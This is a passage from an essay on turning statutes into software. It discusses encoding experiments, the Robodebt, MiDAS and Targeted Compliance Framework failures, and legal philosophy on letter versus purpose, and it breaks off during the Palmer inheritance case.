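One success in six and one in nine are too few to show that lawyers make no difference. The teams were also inexperienced and had only an afternoon. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies like the maker of the American tax-preparation program TurboTax, which has had decades to improve its methods. Still, the experiment is good evidence that including a legally trained person doesn't guarantee a correct tool. Some of the failures were also errors rather than differences of interpretation. The courts agree on the structure of section 523(a), and 13 tools got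 it wrong or implemented it incompletely. More skilled people could have got that part right.

Even a skilled programmer could not write a single correct encoding of "undue hardship", because courts disagree about what it means. In most of the country, they follow the *Brunner* test, named after a court case, which requires debtors to prove that repayment would leave them without a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits, two of the federal appeals regions, instead weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient. A debtor in Boston and another in New York with the same income and the same loan could therefore get different results, so a tool that applies one test nationwide would misstate the law in some regions.

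The teams dealt with the phrase as follows.

| What the tool does with "undue hardship" | Computer science teams (9) | Mixed teams (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out, so that no student loan can be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats the phrase and lets the user decide | 6 | 0 |
| Borrows a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Applies a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sends the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

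The nationality program repeated the phrase "good character". Repeating a phrase encodes the text faithfully but is less useful as advice. A debtor who has never heard of *Brunner* has to guess what hardship a judge would call undue. Three of the computer science teams had come across the *Brunner* test and left it out.

The five mixed teams that applied the courts' tests changed them, because the law students believed that a computer needs sharp categories. Many of the students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. Another tool included a question about whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have also allowed debtors a little money for recreation or a pet.

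All five teams therefore wrote code that was harsher than the courts. Escher and colleagues suggest that researchers study whether turning vague standards into code tends to make them stricter. Five student teams working on one phrase can't settle that, but their results could have a simple explanation. A sharp line is easiest to draw around undisputed cases, and the undisputed cases of hardship are the most desperate ones. That line leaves out everyone whose claim depended on a judge's sympathy or good sense.

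Most participants did not notice the errors. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide real cases. None of the six law students would have let clerks use it that way, and neither would the computer scientist on the successful mixed team.

### Does agreement show that an encoding is right?

An Australian research team tried another way of narrowing the differences. In late 2020, its three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in a language that can mark an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. In the first week, each assistant worked alone on four exceptions that allow "fair dealing" with a protected work for purposes such as study or news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the basic terms their rules would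 use before encoding different sections.

The researchers then measured how similar the encodings were. For two coders who wrote sets of terms A and B, the score is the number of terms they share divided by the average number they wrote:

similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ ((|A| + |B|) / 2)

If one coder writes 40 terms, the other writes 60, and they have 10 in common, the score is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. The researchers scored rules the same way. They also recalculated every score after tidying the files by making names and tenses consistent, dropping words like "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

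| | Terms, as written | Terms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no agreed terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, terms agreed first | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The figure of 4 per cent overstates how much the coders disagreed in the first week. Tidying alone raised it to about 40 per cent, so the coders had often chosen different names for the same thing. They could also write the same rule in different ways. For example, "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or as two ("if A, then C" and "if B, then C"), and both versions always give the same answers. There were only three coders, and they worked on different sections each week, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

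Some of the differences did affect the law, though. Section 40 lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether a dealing is fair, so considering them is a duty. One of the three coders entered them as ordinary statements, which removed the duty. Agreeing on terms also did not lead the coders to agree on rules. In the second week, even after tidying, they shared about 85 per cent of their terms but under 40 per cent of their rules.

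Complete agreement among the three coders would be strong evidence of a correct encoding if they made mistakes independently, because three people are unlikely to make the same error by chance. But a shared discussion or a shared text can lead them to the same error. Section 40 also covers fair dealing for "research or study". One coder made the phrase a single term, while another split it into several. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so the single term may depart from the court's reading. If the coders had all adopted the single term at a meeting like the one in the second week, they would have scored 100 per cent on it, even though all their encodings might differ from the court's reading. Coders who never meet can also make the same mistake. The supposed student-loan escape for fraudsters appeared in the work of several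 of Escher's teams, which had no contact with one another but had all read the same confusingly arranged text.

Cases that courts have already decided are a better check, because the right answer comes from outside the coding team. The Australian researchers recommend building tests from these cases. But Australian courts rule only on actual disputes and don't advise programmers in advance, so for a new kind of case there may be no ruling to test against.

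*The Rule of Law or Robots* goes further and argues that every legal text may have a literal application that departs from the law it was meant to express. It concludes that, because nobody can know beforehand which application that will be, it is unclear how much weight a verdict based on the letter alone deserves. The first part is plausible, and the foundling clause in the nationality program is a good example. The conclusion is too strong for most official work. Under section 12 of the Copyright Act, "a Parliament" means the federal parliament, a state parliament or the legislature of a territory, and it is hard to imagine two competent coders disagreeing about that. An office could apply such provisions thousands of times without trouble, but its staff would have no list of the cases where the wording fails, since anyone who had such a list would have written the exceptions into the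 code.

### Better methods and joint drafting

Supporters of rules as code can fairly reply that the experiments used beginners and that most of the problems have known remedies. With a checked specification, the West Point students would have known what counts as one offence. In Catala, the code sits beside the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two without relying on a flowchart. The Australian researchers set out a longer procedure in which the coder reads the provision, considers it in the context of the whole Act, then considers parliament's purpose, and returns to the wording before writing the rule. They also had their coders mark vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", with an asterisk to warn that a person would have to decide.

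All of this helps because somebody interprets the law once, in the open, before the coding starts, instead of each programmer doing it privately. A minister or a court can find and overrule a written decision that consecutive readings count as one offence, but nobody outside the project is likely to find that decision if it appears only as a loop in a program.

Joint drafting moves the decision from programmers to the people with authority to make it. If drafters had to write code alongside a new speeding law, they would soon find that they had to define what counts as a single offence, and the legislature could put that definition in the Act. Joint drafting avoids the problem on points like this because programmers have no earlier text to misread.

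However, it doesn't help with laws already in force, and some vagueness is deliberate. Legislatures use open terms so that courts can apply them to situations nobody has thought of yet. Drafters under pressure to supply code may be tempted to replace such terms with precise rules, as the law students did with "undue hardship". The code would then match the law only because the drafters had changed the law to fit it.

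Drafters also have to decide which version prevails if the text and the code differ. If the text prevails, the code is still only one reading of it, though a well-informed one. If the code prevails, the rule set states the law by definition and the argument's first premise holds. But then most citizens, and many of the legislators who voted for the law, could not read it.

### Encoding by language models

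A language model can now draft code from a section of a statute very quickly, so the exercise is easy to repeat. A model trained on legal writing may well have *Brunner* in its training data, which would give it an advantage over most of the computer science teams in the bankruptcy experiment. But someone still has to choose a test for undue hardship and decide whether the poverty line is a fair substitute for a minimal standard of living. If the person who writes the prompt doesn't make these choices, the code will still reflect one choice or another, possibly with no sign that there was anything to decide.

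Because a model can easily repeat its work, developers can check it in a new way, by having it encode the same section 50 times and looking closely wherever the versions disagree. This should expose random slips, and it may also reveal places where the statute is unclear. It is less likely to catch a misreading that the wording encourages, because all 50 versions could contain it. Using several different models is of limited help if they learned from much the same texts. The 52 students at West Point, who did not confer, were probably more independent of one another than such models are.

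### Whose reading the computer applies

The West Point team concluded from its experiment that governments should be careful about handing this work to outside contractors. Details that looked minor had made a large difference to the number of tickets, and the team thought such decisions belong to someone with the authority to make rules. Surden, who chaired the session at the same conference, pointed out that private companies already make such decisions on a large scale without much notice. TurboTax contains many judgments about tax law that its designers made and the IRS accepts more or less without question.

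Official encodings also reflect their authors' interpretations. In Australia only a court can interpret a statute conclusively, so a department that encodes its own legislation is giving its own view of it, and in the Robodebt scheme the department's view was wrong. Developers who train a model on an encoding's answers pass that view on to the model. They could train one model on the tickets from a student's program that counts every reading as an offence, and another on the tickets from a program that counts each journey once. Each model might achieve an output match of 100 per cent with the program it learned from, yet the first might send several hundred tickets to a driver who would get one from the second.

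## Government systems whose rules misstated the law

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government calculated debts with a rule that conflicted with its own social security statute and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, heard 115 witnesses and reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which describes how the rule worked and how it stayed in use despite so many checks.

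Two departments were responsible. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services looked after benefits policy.

### Fortnightly income and annual data

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who worked one fortnight and had no work the next would get little or nothing for the first and full support for the second. The Commission connects this test to the purpose of the benefit, which was to support people in the periods when they were in need.

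The tax office instead had reports from employers of how much they had paid each worker and over what period, though the period could be as broad as the whole financial year. For years, Human Services had compared these figures with the earnings people declared to Centrelink and used the mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for checking. Staff would read each file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details.

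Under Robodebt, the recipient instead got a letter with instructions to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit as though the recipient had earned that amount every fortnight.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that people on benefit can earn $150 a fortnight without losing anything, and that every dollar above this reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

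reduction = 0.5 × (fortnightly income − $150)

A warehouse worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, the worker has no earnings, claims benefit and truthfully declares an income of zero. The correct reduction is zero, so the worker owes nothing. The employer, however, reports $26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. As long as the benefit is at least $425 a fortnight, the calculation becomes:

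- reduction per fortnight: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425
- debt for 13 fortnights on benefit: 13 × $425 = $5,525

The government also added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", to many debts. In this case the penalty would bring the demand to $6,077.50.

Averaging does not always give the wrong answer. The three people below each earn $26,000 in the year and claim benefit for 13 fortnights.

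| Person | Actual earnings | Income declared per fortnight on benefit | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earner who declares everything | $1,000 every fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Warehouse worker | $2,000 while employed, nothing while on benefit | $0 | $0 | $5,525 |
| Steady earner who declares nothing | $1,000 every fortnight | $0 | $5,525 | $5,525 |

If programmers tested the averaging rule only on steady earners, it would give the same result as the statute every time. But the honest warehouse worker and the steady earner who hid an income look the same in annual data, because both have the same yearly total and both declared nothing. In this example, if the employer had reported which 26 weeks the job covered, averaging over those weeks would have assigned $2,000 to each of the right fortnights and produced no debt.

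Steady earnings are also a poor assumption for people who need benefits, because many of them have casual, part-time or intermittent jobs, as Murphy (2021) observes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment of the Federal Court. Peter Whiteford, an expert on social security who advised the Commission, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are particularly likely to be affected, since the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a degree in November and starts a full-time job in January has wages in the second half of the tax year, which runs from July to June. Averaging over the year attributes some of those wages to the months of study.

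### The legal advice before the scheme began

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that the Act required officials to consider actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. The department's policy advice at the time also warned that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

In February 2015, Human Services put the proposal to ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, and acknowledged in its paper that the law would have to change. Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

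By 3 March, the departments had a version ready for Cabinet that said no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it, and the government included it in the May budget as the main part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Asking Parliament to authorise the averaging rule would have been awkward because the debts went back to 2010. As the Commission points out, the new law would have had to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to receive. The government avoided that debate, so Parliament never approved the rule. Cabinet approved the scheme, but on the basis of a document that misdescribed it.

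In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission announced its finding that Mark Withnell, an official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during the preparation of the Cabinet submission (NACC, 2026). According to SBS News, the commission did not find Morrison corrupt, and said shortcomings in the departments explained his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

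### Twenty thousand letters a week

Human Services tested the scheme manually in 2015 and fully introduced the online version in September 2016. The last stage of a limited release covered about 1,000 people. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as its staff had previously checked in a year.

In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Many had moved since leaving benefits, and the department wrote to their old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used. It also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Its website had told recipients to keep their payslips for only six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those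 who had gone through the online process.

Some people responded and were still given a debt calculated by averaging. They confirmed the employer's name and the total because both were correct, but had no warning that the department would then spread the total across weeks when they had not been working.

In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about the errors averaging was causing. Newspapers reported a young man's suicide. The government replied that recipients could correct the figures, and that it used averages only for those who had not done so. In a new opinion, a Social Services lawyer said the department could rely on averages "as a last resort", but cited no statute or court decision.

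The government's answer has a practical point, because an agency needs some way to deal with people who ignore its letters. But Human Services staff could already ask employers for pay records, as they had done before. Failing to answer a letter also isn't evidence that a person earned the same amount every fortnight.

### Checks that missed the rule

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began examining Robodebt in early 2017. The examination came closer than most software testing to checking whether the system's rules were the right ones. The Ombudsman reviewed the business rules, the detailed instructions that the software implemented, and reported that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers cited that conclusion for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

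The Ombudsman relied partly on Social Services for information about the law. The department first sent the new opinion supporting averaging and withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. The proposal had always included that opportunity. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. NACC did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because much of the evidence from its own investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

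The government also had rulings from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside a number of Robodebts because an average could not prove what a person had actually earned. If Human Services thought the tribunal was wrong, it should have referred the cases to Social Services so that the two departments could consider an appeal. Instead it corrected the individual debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders could notice the pattern, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

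In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it. In 2019, a recipient, Masterton, challenged a debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish the debt, and that the agency could either defend the method in court or recalculate the debt from other evidence. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method.

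A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, was harder to avoid. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had also concluded that averages could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. On 19 November, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data. On 25 November, the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in raising Amato's debt by averaging, adding the penalty and seizing a tax refund to pay for it. It also agreed to pay $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which had brought the case. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the court made orders two days later with the consent of both sides.

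### What would testing the software have found?

In the chain from a value to a computer system, the main error in Robodebt entered between the statute and the business rules. An output-match test against those rules would have used them to calculate the expected debt, so the software would have passed by demanding $5,525 from the warehouse worker. More test cases of the same kind would not have revealed the error.

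Such a test could have found other faults, because the software did not always follow its specification. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same wages twice. It also treated some allowances wrongly. These are ordinary programming errors, and Human Services might have found more of them if it had properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch. But the scheme would still have been unlawful even if programmers had fixed them all.

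To find the main error, somebody had to calculate a few debts directly from the statute and compare them with the system's results. The calculation for the warehouse worker takes a minute by hand and needs no access to the code. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could then make this kind of comparison. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it requires a change in the law.

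### Refunds and compensation

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The average demand was therefore a little over $4,000. The Commission gives slightly different totals, including $746 million in refunds.

Not all of those 433,000 people had received the correct benefit. Some, like the steady earner in the example who declared nothing, may have owed all or part of what the government demanded. Nobody has established how many, because that would mean collecting everyone's old payslips. The court's declaration covers only debts that the government based on averaged tax data alone, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. An official who had a contract showing a fixed wage could still have used the average lawfully.

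In 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It then settled a class action for $112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement and negotiated another, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over $2.4 billion, more than the government originally hoped to save.

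Claimants could choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected from October 2026 to March 2027. The lawyers administering the scheme do not expect to begin paying individually assessed claims until mid-2028, more than eight years after the Amato case.

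### Fraud findings in Michigan and a strange question in Colorado

Michigan's unemployment agency made a related mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could issue a fraud finding without a person reviewing the case. Fraud requires an intentional falsehood under Michigan law, but a mismatch can also arise because an employer made an error or a claimant misunderstood a question. The state later reversed thousands of the fraud findings.

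As with Robodebt, the error was in the rule the agency adopted for applying the statute, which here treated a mismatch as proof of intent. If testers had used that rule to decide which claimants were fraudulent, the software's findings would have matched theirs. To find the error, they would have needed some cases in which a claimant had made an honest mistake, and someone who knew the law to tell them these were not fraud.

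The American legal scholar Danielle Citron wrote in 2008 that the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state used to decide who qualified for public assistance, asked applicants for food aid whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues note in the background to their bankruptcy experiment that the word did not appear in any legal text or in the supplementary administrative materials.

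The question must therefore have been added when someone turned the rules into software. Nobody with legal authority seems to have approved it, at least in writing. If the written rules were the specification, a reviewer could have found the error by looking for the question's source in them. An output-match test would have been less reliable, because it would reveal the error only if answering "yes" changed somebody's benefit. Otherwise, the system's decisions would all match the rules while the state kept asking people who applied for food assistance an insulting question.

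Escher and colleagues also report that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals so they can submit lower bids. This is a reason to expect errors like Colorado's in other systems, including errors that even a simple comparison with the written rules would find.

### When "must" became "may"

In the fourth case, the software applied the law correctly for years, until Parliament changed it. Australia introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework in 2018 to make unemployed people carry out tasks such as looking for work and attending appointments. People who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "Penalty Zone". A third failure there cancels their benefit, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

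An official at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the failure. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically. This followed the statute, which said the head of the employment department "must" cancel the payment in these circumstances.

In April 2022, Parliament replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when a person had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory document gave the example of someone who misses an appointment in the morning but attends later the same day. Nobody changed the software, which continued to cancel payments as soon as officials recorded a failure, without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the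 Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) finds that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the employment department paused them in July 2024.

The Ombudsman traces the error to the drafting of the amendment. The department's policy staff thought they were giving existing practice a better legal basis. They assumed their legal colleagues knew how the automation worked, while the legal staff assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that it intended no change in process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

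The department had some support for its view, because the explanatory document also said that no change of process was expected. One could therefore argue that the software still served the amendment's purpose. But the same document said that officials would be able to withhold a penalty that was "not the appropriate response to the person's failure", and Parliament had enacted words that allowed this. If officials never considered whether to withhold the penalty, the change from "must" to "may" had no practical effect.

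The error arose when the law changed but the encoded rule was not updated. Parliament had approved the original rule, but no one with the necessary authority had approved its continued use. The department routinely tested the software against its business rules before each release, but the Ombudsman could not be satisfied that these tests also checked it against the law. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that lacked legal support, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

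Even a list of correct outcomes would have been difficult to write after the amendment, because the law no longer specified whether a person without an excuse should lose the payment. Two officials could lawfully reach different decisions on the same facts. A cancellation that nobody had considered was unlawful, even if a conscientious official would have chosen it, and a tester could not tell from the facts and the result alone whether an official had considered anything. The software lacked a step in which it prompted the official to record a separate decision to cancel, much as the nationality program did with the minister's discretion.

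The department learned of the problem in September 2023 from external lawyers who were advising it on something else. It received draft advice in March 2024 but continued to cancel payments until July. Another 45 people then lost their payments under a related section before the department paused those cancellations in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered that the department had left the risk with job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

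The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system in June 2025 and found broader problems. Repeated changes had made the software unstable, and its logic did not match the framework's policy or legislative intent. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) says the employment department accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

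### Were these failures of administration?

A defender of rule-following could reply that none of these cases counts against applying the law faithfully, because nobody in them applied it faithfully. Officials disregarded legal advice or failed to update a program, and the computers then carried out the wrong instructions. In his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Andrew Podger, who spent decades in the Australian public service, calls Robodebt "a truly terrible story of maladministration". Murphy similarly describes "a massive failure of public administration".

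This is largely right for Robodebt. The rule did harm even when applied by hand. In the 2015 pilot, staff used tax data to raise debts against people who did not reply. The statute would have protected the warehouse worker. Its fortnightly test served the purpose of helping people when they had no income, and a program that applied the test to accurate pay records would have found no debt. The argument that written rules are a poor guide to values needs different examples, such as the British Universal Credit system and the Dutch childcare benefit, where officials applied enacted rules much as they were written.

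The reply is less successful as a defence of the argument that an output match shows alignment. That argument's first premise is that the rule set correctly states the law. In practice, this depends on administrators, who decide which business rules to adopt and whether to revise them after an amendment. Calling their mistakes maladministration explains why the premise was false, but a tester with only the software and its specification would still have had no sign of the error.

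Such mistakes can also happen without dishonesty. The Ombudsman's account of the Targeted Compliance Framework describes rushed work and colleagues who misunderstood one another, problems that replacing dishonest officials with honest ones would not have fixed. By contrast, the Royal Commission into Robodebt found in 2023 that there had been dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, although Murphy had written in 2021 that there was little evidence that those responsible knew it was unlawful, and had preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up".

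Calling Robodebt "maladministration" can obscure the effects of automation. Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averages, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure reflected their real earnings. The warehouse worker could then have told an official about losing the job, and the official could have checked with the employer. Human Services removed most of those conversations because the expected savings depended on it. This allowed it to apply the same mistaken rule to thousands of people a week, while giving anyone far fewer chances to notice that a debt made no sense.

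## How a rule and its purpose come apart

The argument's second premise, that what the law requires serves the values behind it, can fail even when the drafters were careful and the program applies their words exactly. The Robodebt case did not test this premise, because its software applied a rule that Parliament had never enacted.

### Aristotle on equity

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed that laws are universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is correct. Legislators then settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. Aristotle doesn't blame them or the law, because he thinks human affairs are too varied for general words to fit every case.

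Aristotle's remedy is equity, which he calls "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". Whoever decides the case should say what the legislator would have said if present, and would have put into the law if aware of the case. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone. Equity in this sense requires officials to work out what the legislator would have wanted rather than follow their own preferences.

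Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law against wounding with weapons. The law has to use broad terms, since a lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon. A man who hits someone while wearing a finger-ring therefore breaks the law as written, but in Aristotle's view he is innocent of the crime. Legislators overlook some of these cases. In others, they see the problem but can't define things exactly, so they write the broad rule and rely on someone to correct for it later. A program that applies the broad wording to everyone leaves nobody to make that correction.

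Judges still correct overly literal readings of rules. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship. The statute required a year's "continuous residence" immediately before the application. In 2019 the High Court consulted the Oxford English Dictionary and held that the year must be unbroken, so even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. The Court of Appeal called this "overly literal" and preferred a reading that allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. A program that applied the dictionary definition would have rejected applicants for taking a short holiday abroad.

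### Vehicles in the park

The best-known modern argument about the letter and purpose of a rule concerns an imaginary sign forbidding vehicles in a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the example to defend the view that people can identify what the law is without deciding what it ought to be. In Hart's account, a rule has a core of settled meaning, so an ordinary car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around that core, where a judge has to choose whether the rule applies.

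Three years later, in *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of language open texture and gave two reasons for it. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts. Their aim is also partly unsettled, because they haven't decided how much it matters in cases they didn't imagine. People who ban vehicles to keep a park peaceful have decided that peace is worth more than motorists' convenience, but until a child arrives with an electric toy car, they haven't decided whether it is worth more than the child's fun. On this account, asking about a rule's purpose won't always settle what its words leave open.

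Some of Hart's critics feared that judges who separated law from purpose would settle doubtful cases mindlessly. In an example from Pomona College course notes, a judge applying a ban on vehicles in a park might notice that all past cases concerned self-propelled things with four wheels that people normally use on land. That test would allow helicopters to land in the park but exclude large battery-powered toy cars. Hart replied in part that the critics exaggerated how much of the law is unclear. The worry is more serious for a model trained on past decisions, because it might learn exactly that pattern.

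Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, argued that a rule's wording alone does not settle even the core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it would endanger nobody and make no noise. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations and two men arrested under it. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The passenger fits the wording better, but the law was presumably meant to keep out people like the second man.

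According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. His example, a military truck mounted in a park as a war memorial, does not prove so broad a claim. A park keeper can enforce a ban on vehicles by turning away a delivery van without thinking about the ban's purpose, and will nearly always be right. Fuller could answer that the van seems easy only because the keeper already knows what parks are for. Both sides can still agree that a clear word sometimes covers a case that the rule's purpose does not.

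The truck is harder to deal with than the toy car for anyone encoding a rule. Programmers can see that a phrase like "good character" is vague and leave it to a person, as they did in the nationality program. They get no such warning with the truck, because it is clearly a "vehicle". A program applying the rule would refuse the memorial just as it would refuse the van.

### Rules as generalisations

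In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained why rules can fail to match their purposes by treating every rule as a generalisation. In his example, a diner's dog runs about barking, and the restaurant owner bans dogs to spare the other customers. The owner has generalised from one disruptive dog to all dogs, most of which might be disruptive. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-trained guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a screeching parrot.

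*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) makes the same point about drink-driving laws. Some drivers who have had a drink pose no special risk, and some sober drivers are dangerous. Legislators still forbid driving after drinking, because drinking raises the risk overall and the police can test for it.

Legislators can reduce the misfit by adding exceptions, but each exception is another generalisation. An exception for guide dogs, for example, would also admit a badly trained guide dog. The owner can't avoid the problem by admitting every dog that turns out to be quiet, because that would replace the ban on dogs with a ban on nuisance. In Schauer's account, something is a rule only if people keep applying it where the generalisation behind it fails. Schauer defends this practice mainly because officials who judge each case afresh are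 slower and make mistakes of their own.

### A thousand applicants

The hospital-visit benefit can show how much such misfits matter. Suppose that 1,000 pensioners apply, that the purpose is to pay those who cannot otherwise afford the trip, and that someone has established the truth about each of them. With invented numbers, the results under the six conditions might be these:

| | Cannot afford the trip | Can afford it | Total |
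|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions | 330 | 50 | 380 |
| Fails a condition | 70 | 550 | 620 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The 50 include people like the retired surgeon with a large pension and little capital. The 70 include wives of in-patients who live too far from the hospital. Judged by its purpose, the rule is wrong in these 120 of the 1,000 cases. A program that copies the rule perfectly therefore matches the rule's output in 100 per cent of cases, but its output fits the rule's purpose in only 88 per cent.

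A second program might depart from the rule in 50 cases and correct an error each time, leaving 70 errors. Its output match would be lower, at 95 per cent, but its agreement with the purpose would be higher, at 93 per cent. A tester who ranked the two programs by output match would therefore put the one that serves the purpose better in second place.

Departing from the rule is no virtue in itself, however. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the rule is wrong by its purpose, *d* the share in which a program departs from the rule, and *c* the share of those departures that correct an error. Since the only possible answers are to pay or refuse, every departure either corrects an error or creates one, so:

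agreement with purpose = 1 − e + d(2c − 1)

Here *e* is 0.12 and *d* is 0.05. The outcome then depends on *c*:

| Program | Output match | Agreement with purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the rule perfectly | 100% | 88% |
| Departs in 50 cases, always correcting an error | 95% | 93% |
| Departs in 50 cases at random | 95% | about 84% |
| Departs in 50 cases, always creating an error | 95% | 83% |

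To do better than the copy, a program has to be right in more than half of the cases where it departs from the rule. Random departures do badly because the rule was right in 88 per cent of cases. The last three programs have the same output match, so that figure cannot distinguish the best of the four programs from the worst.

Programs can also agree with the purpose equally often and still differ in whom they help. The second program might make its 50 corrections by refusing people who can afford the trip, and all 70 needy applicants would still go without. Or it might pay 50 of those 70 and leave 20 without help. It would score 93 per cent either way, but anyone who cares about relieving need would prefer the second result. That result would also require the office to make 430 payments instead of 330.

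### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

In 1882 Elmer Palmer, aged 16, poisoned his grandfather in New York State. The grandfather's will left Elmer most of the estate, and Elmer feared that his grandfather would change it. The victim's two daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting. The will was valid under the state's statutes, which set out how a person could make or revoke a will but contained no exception for an heir who had murdered the testator.

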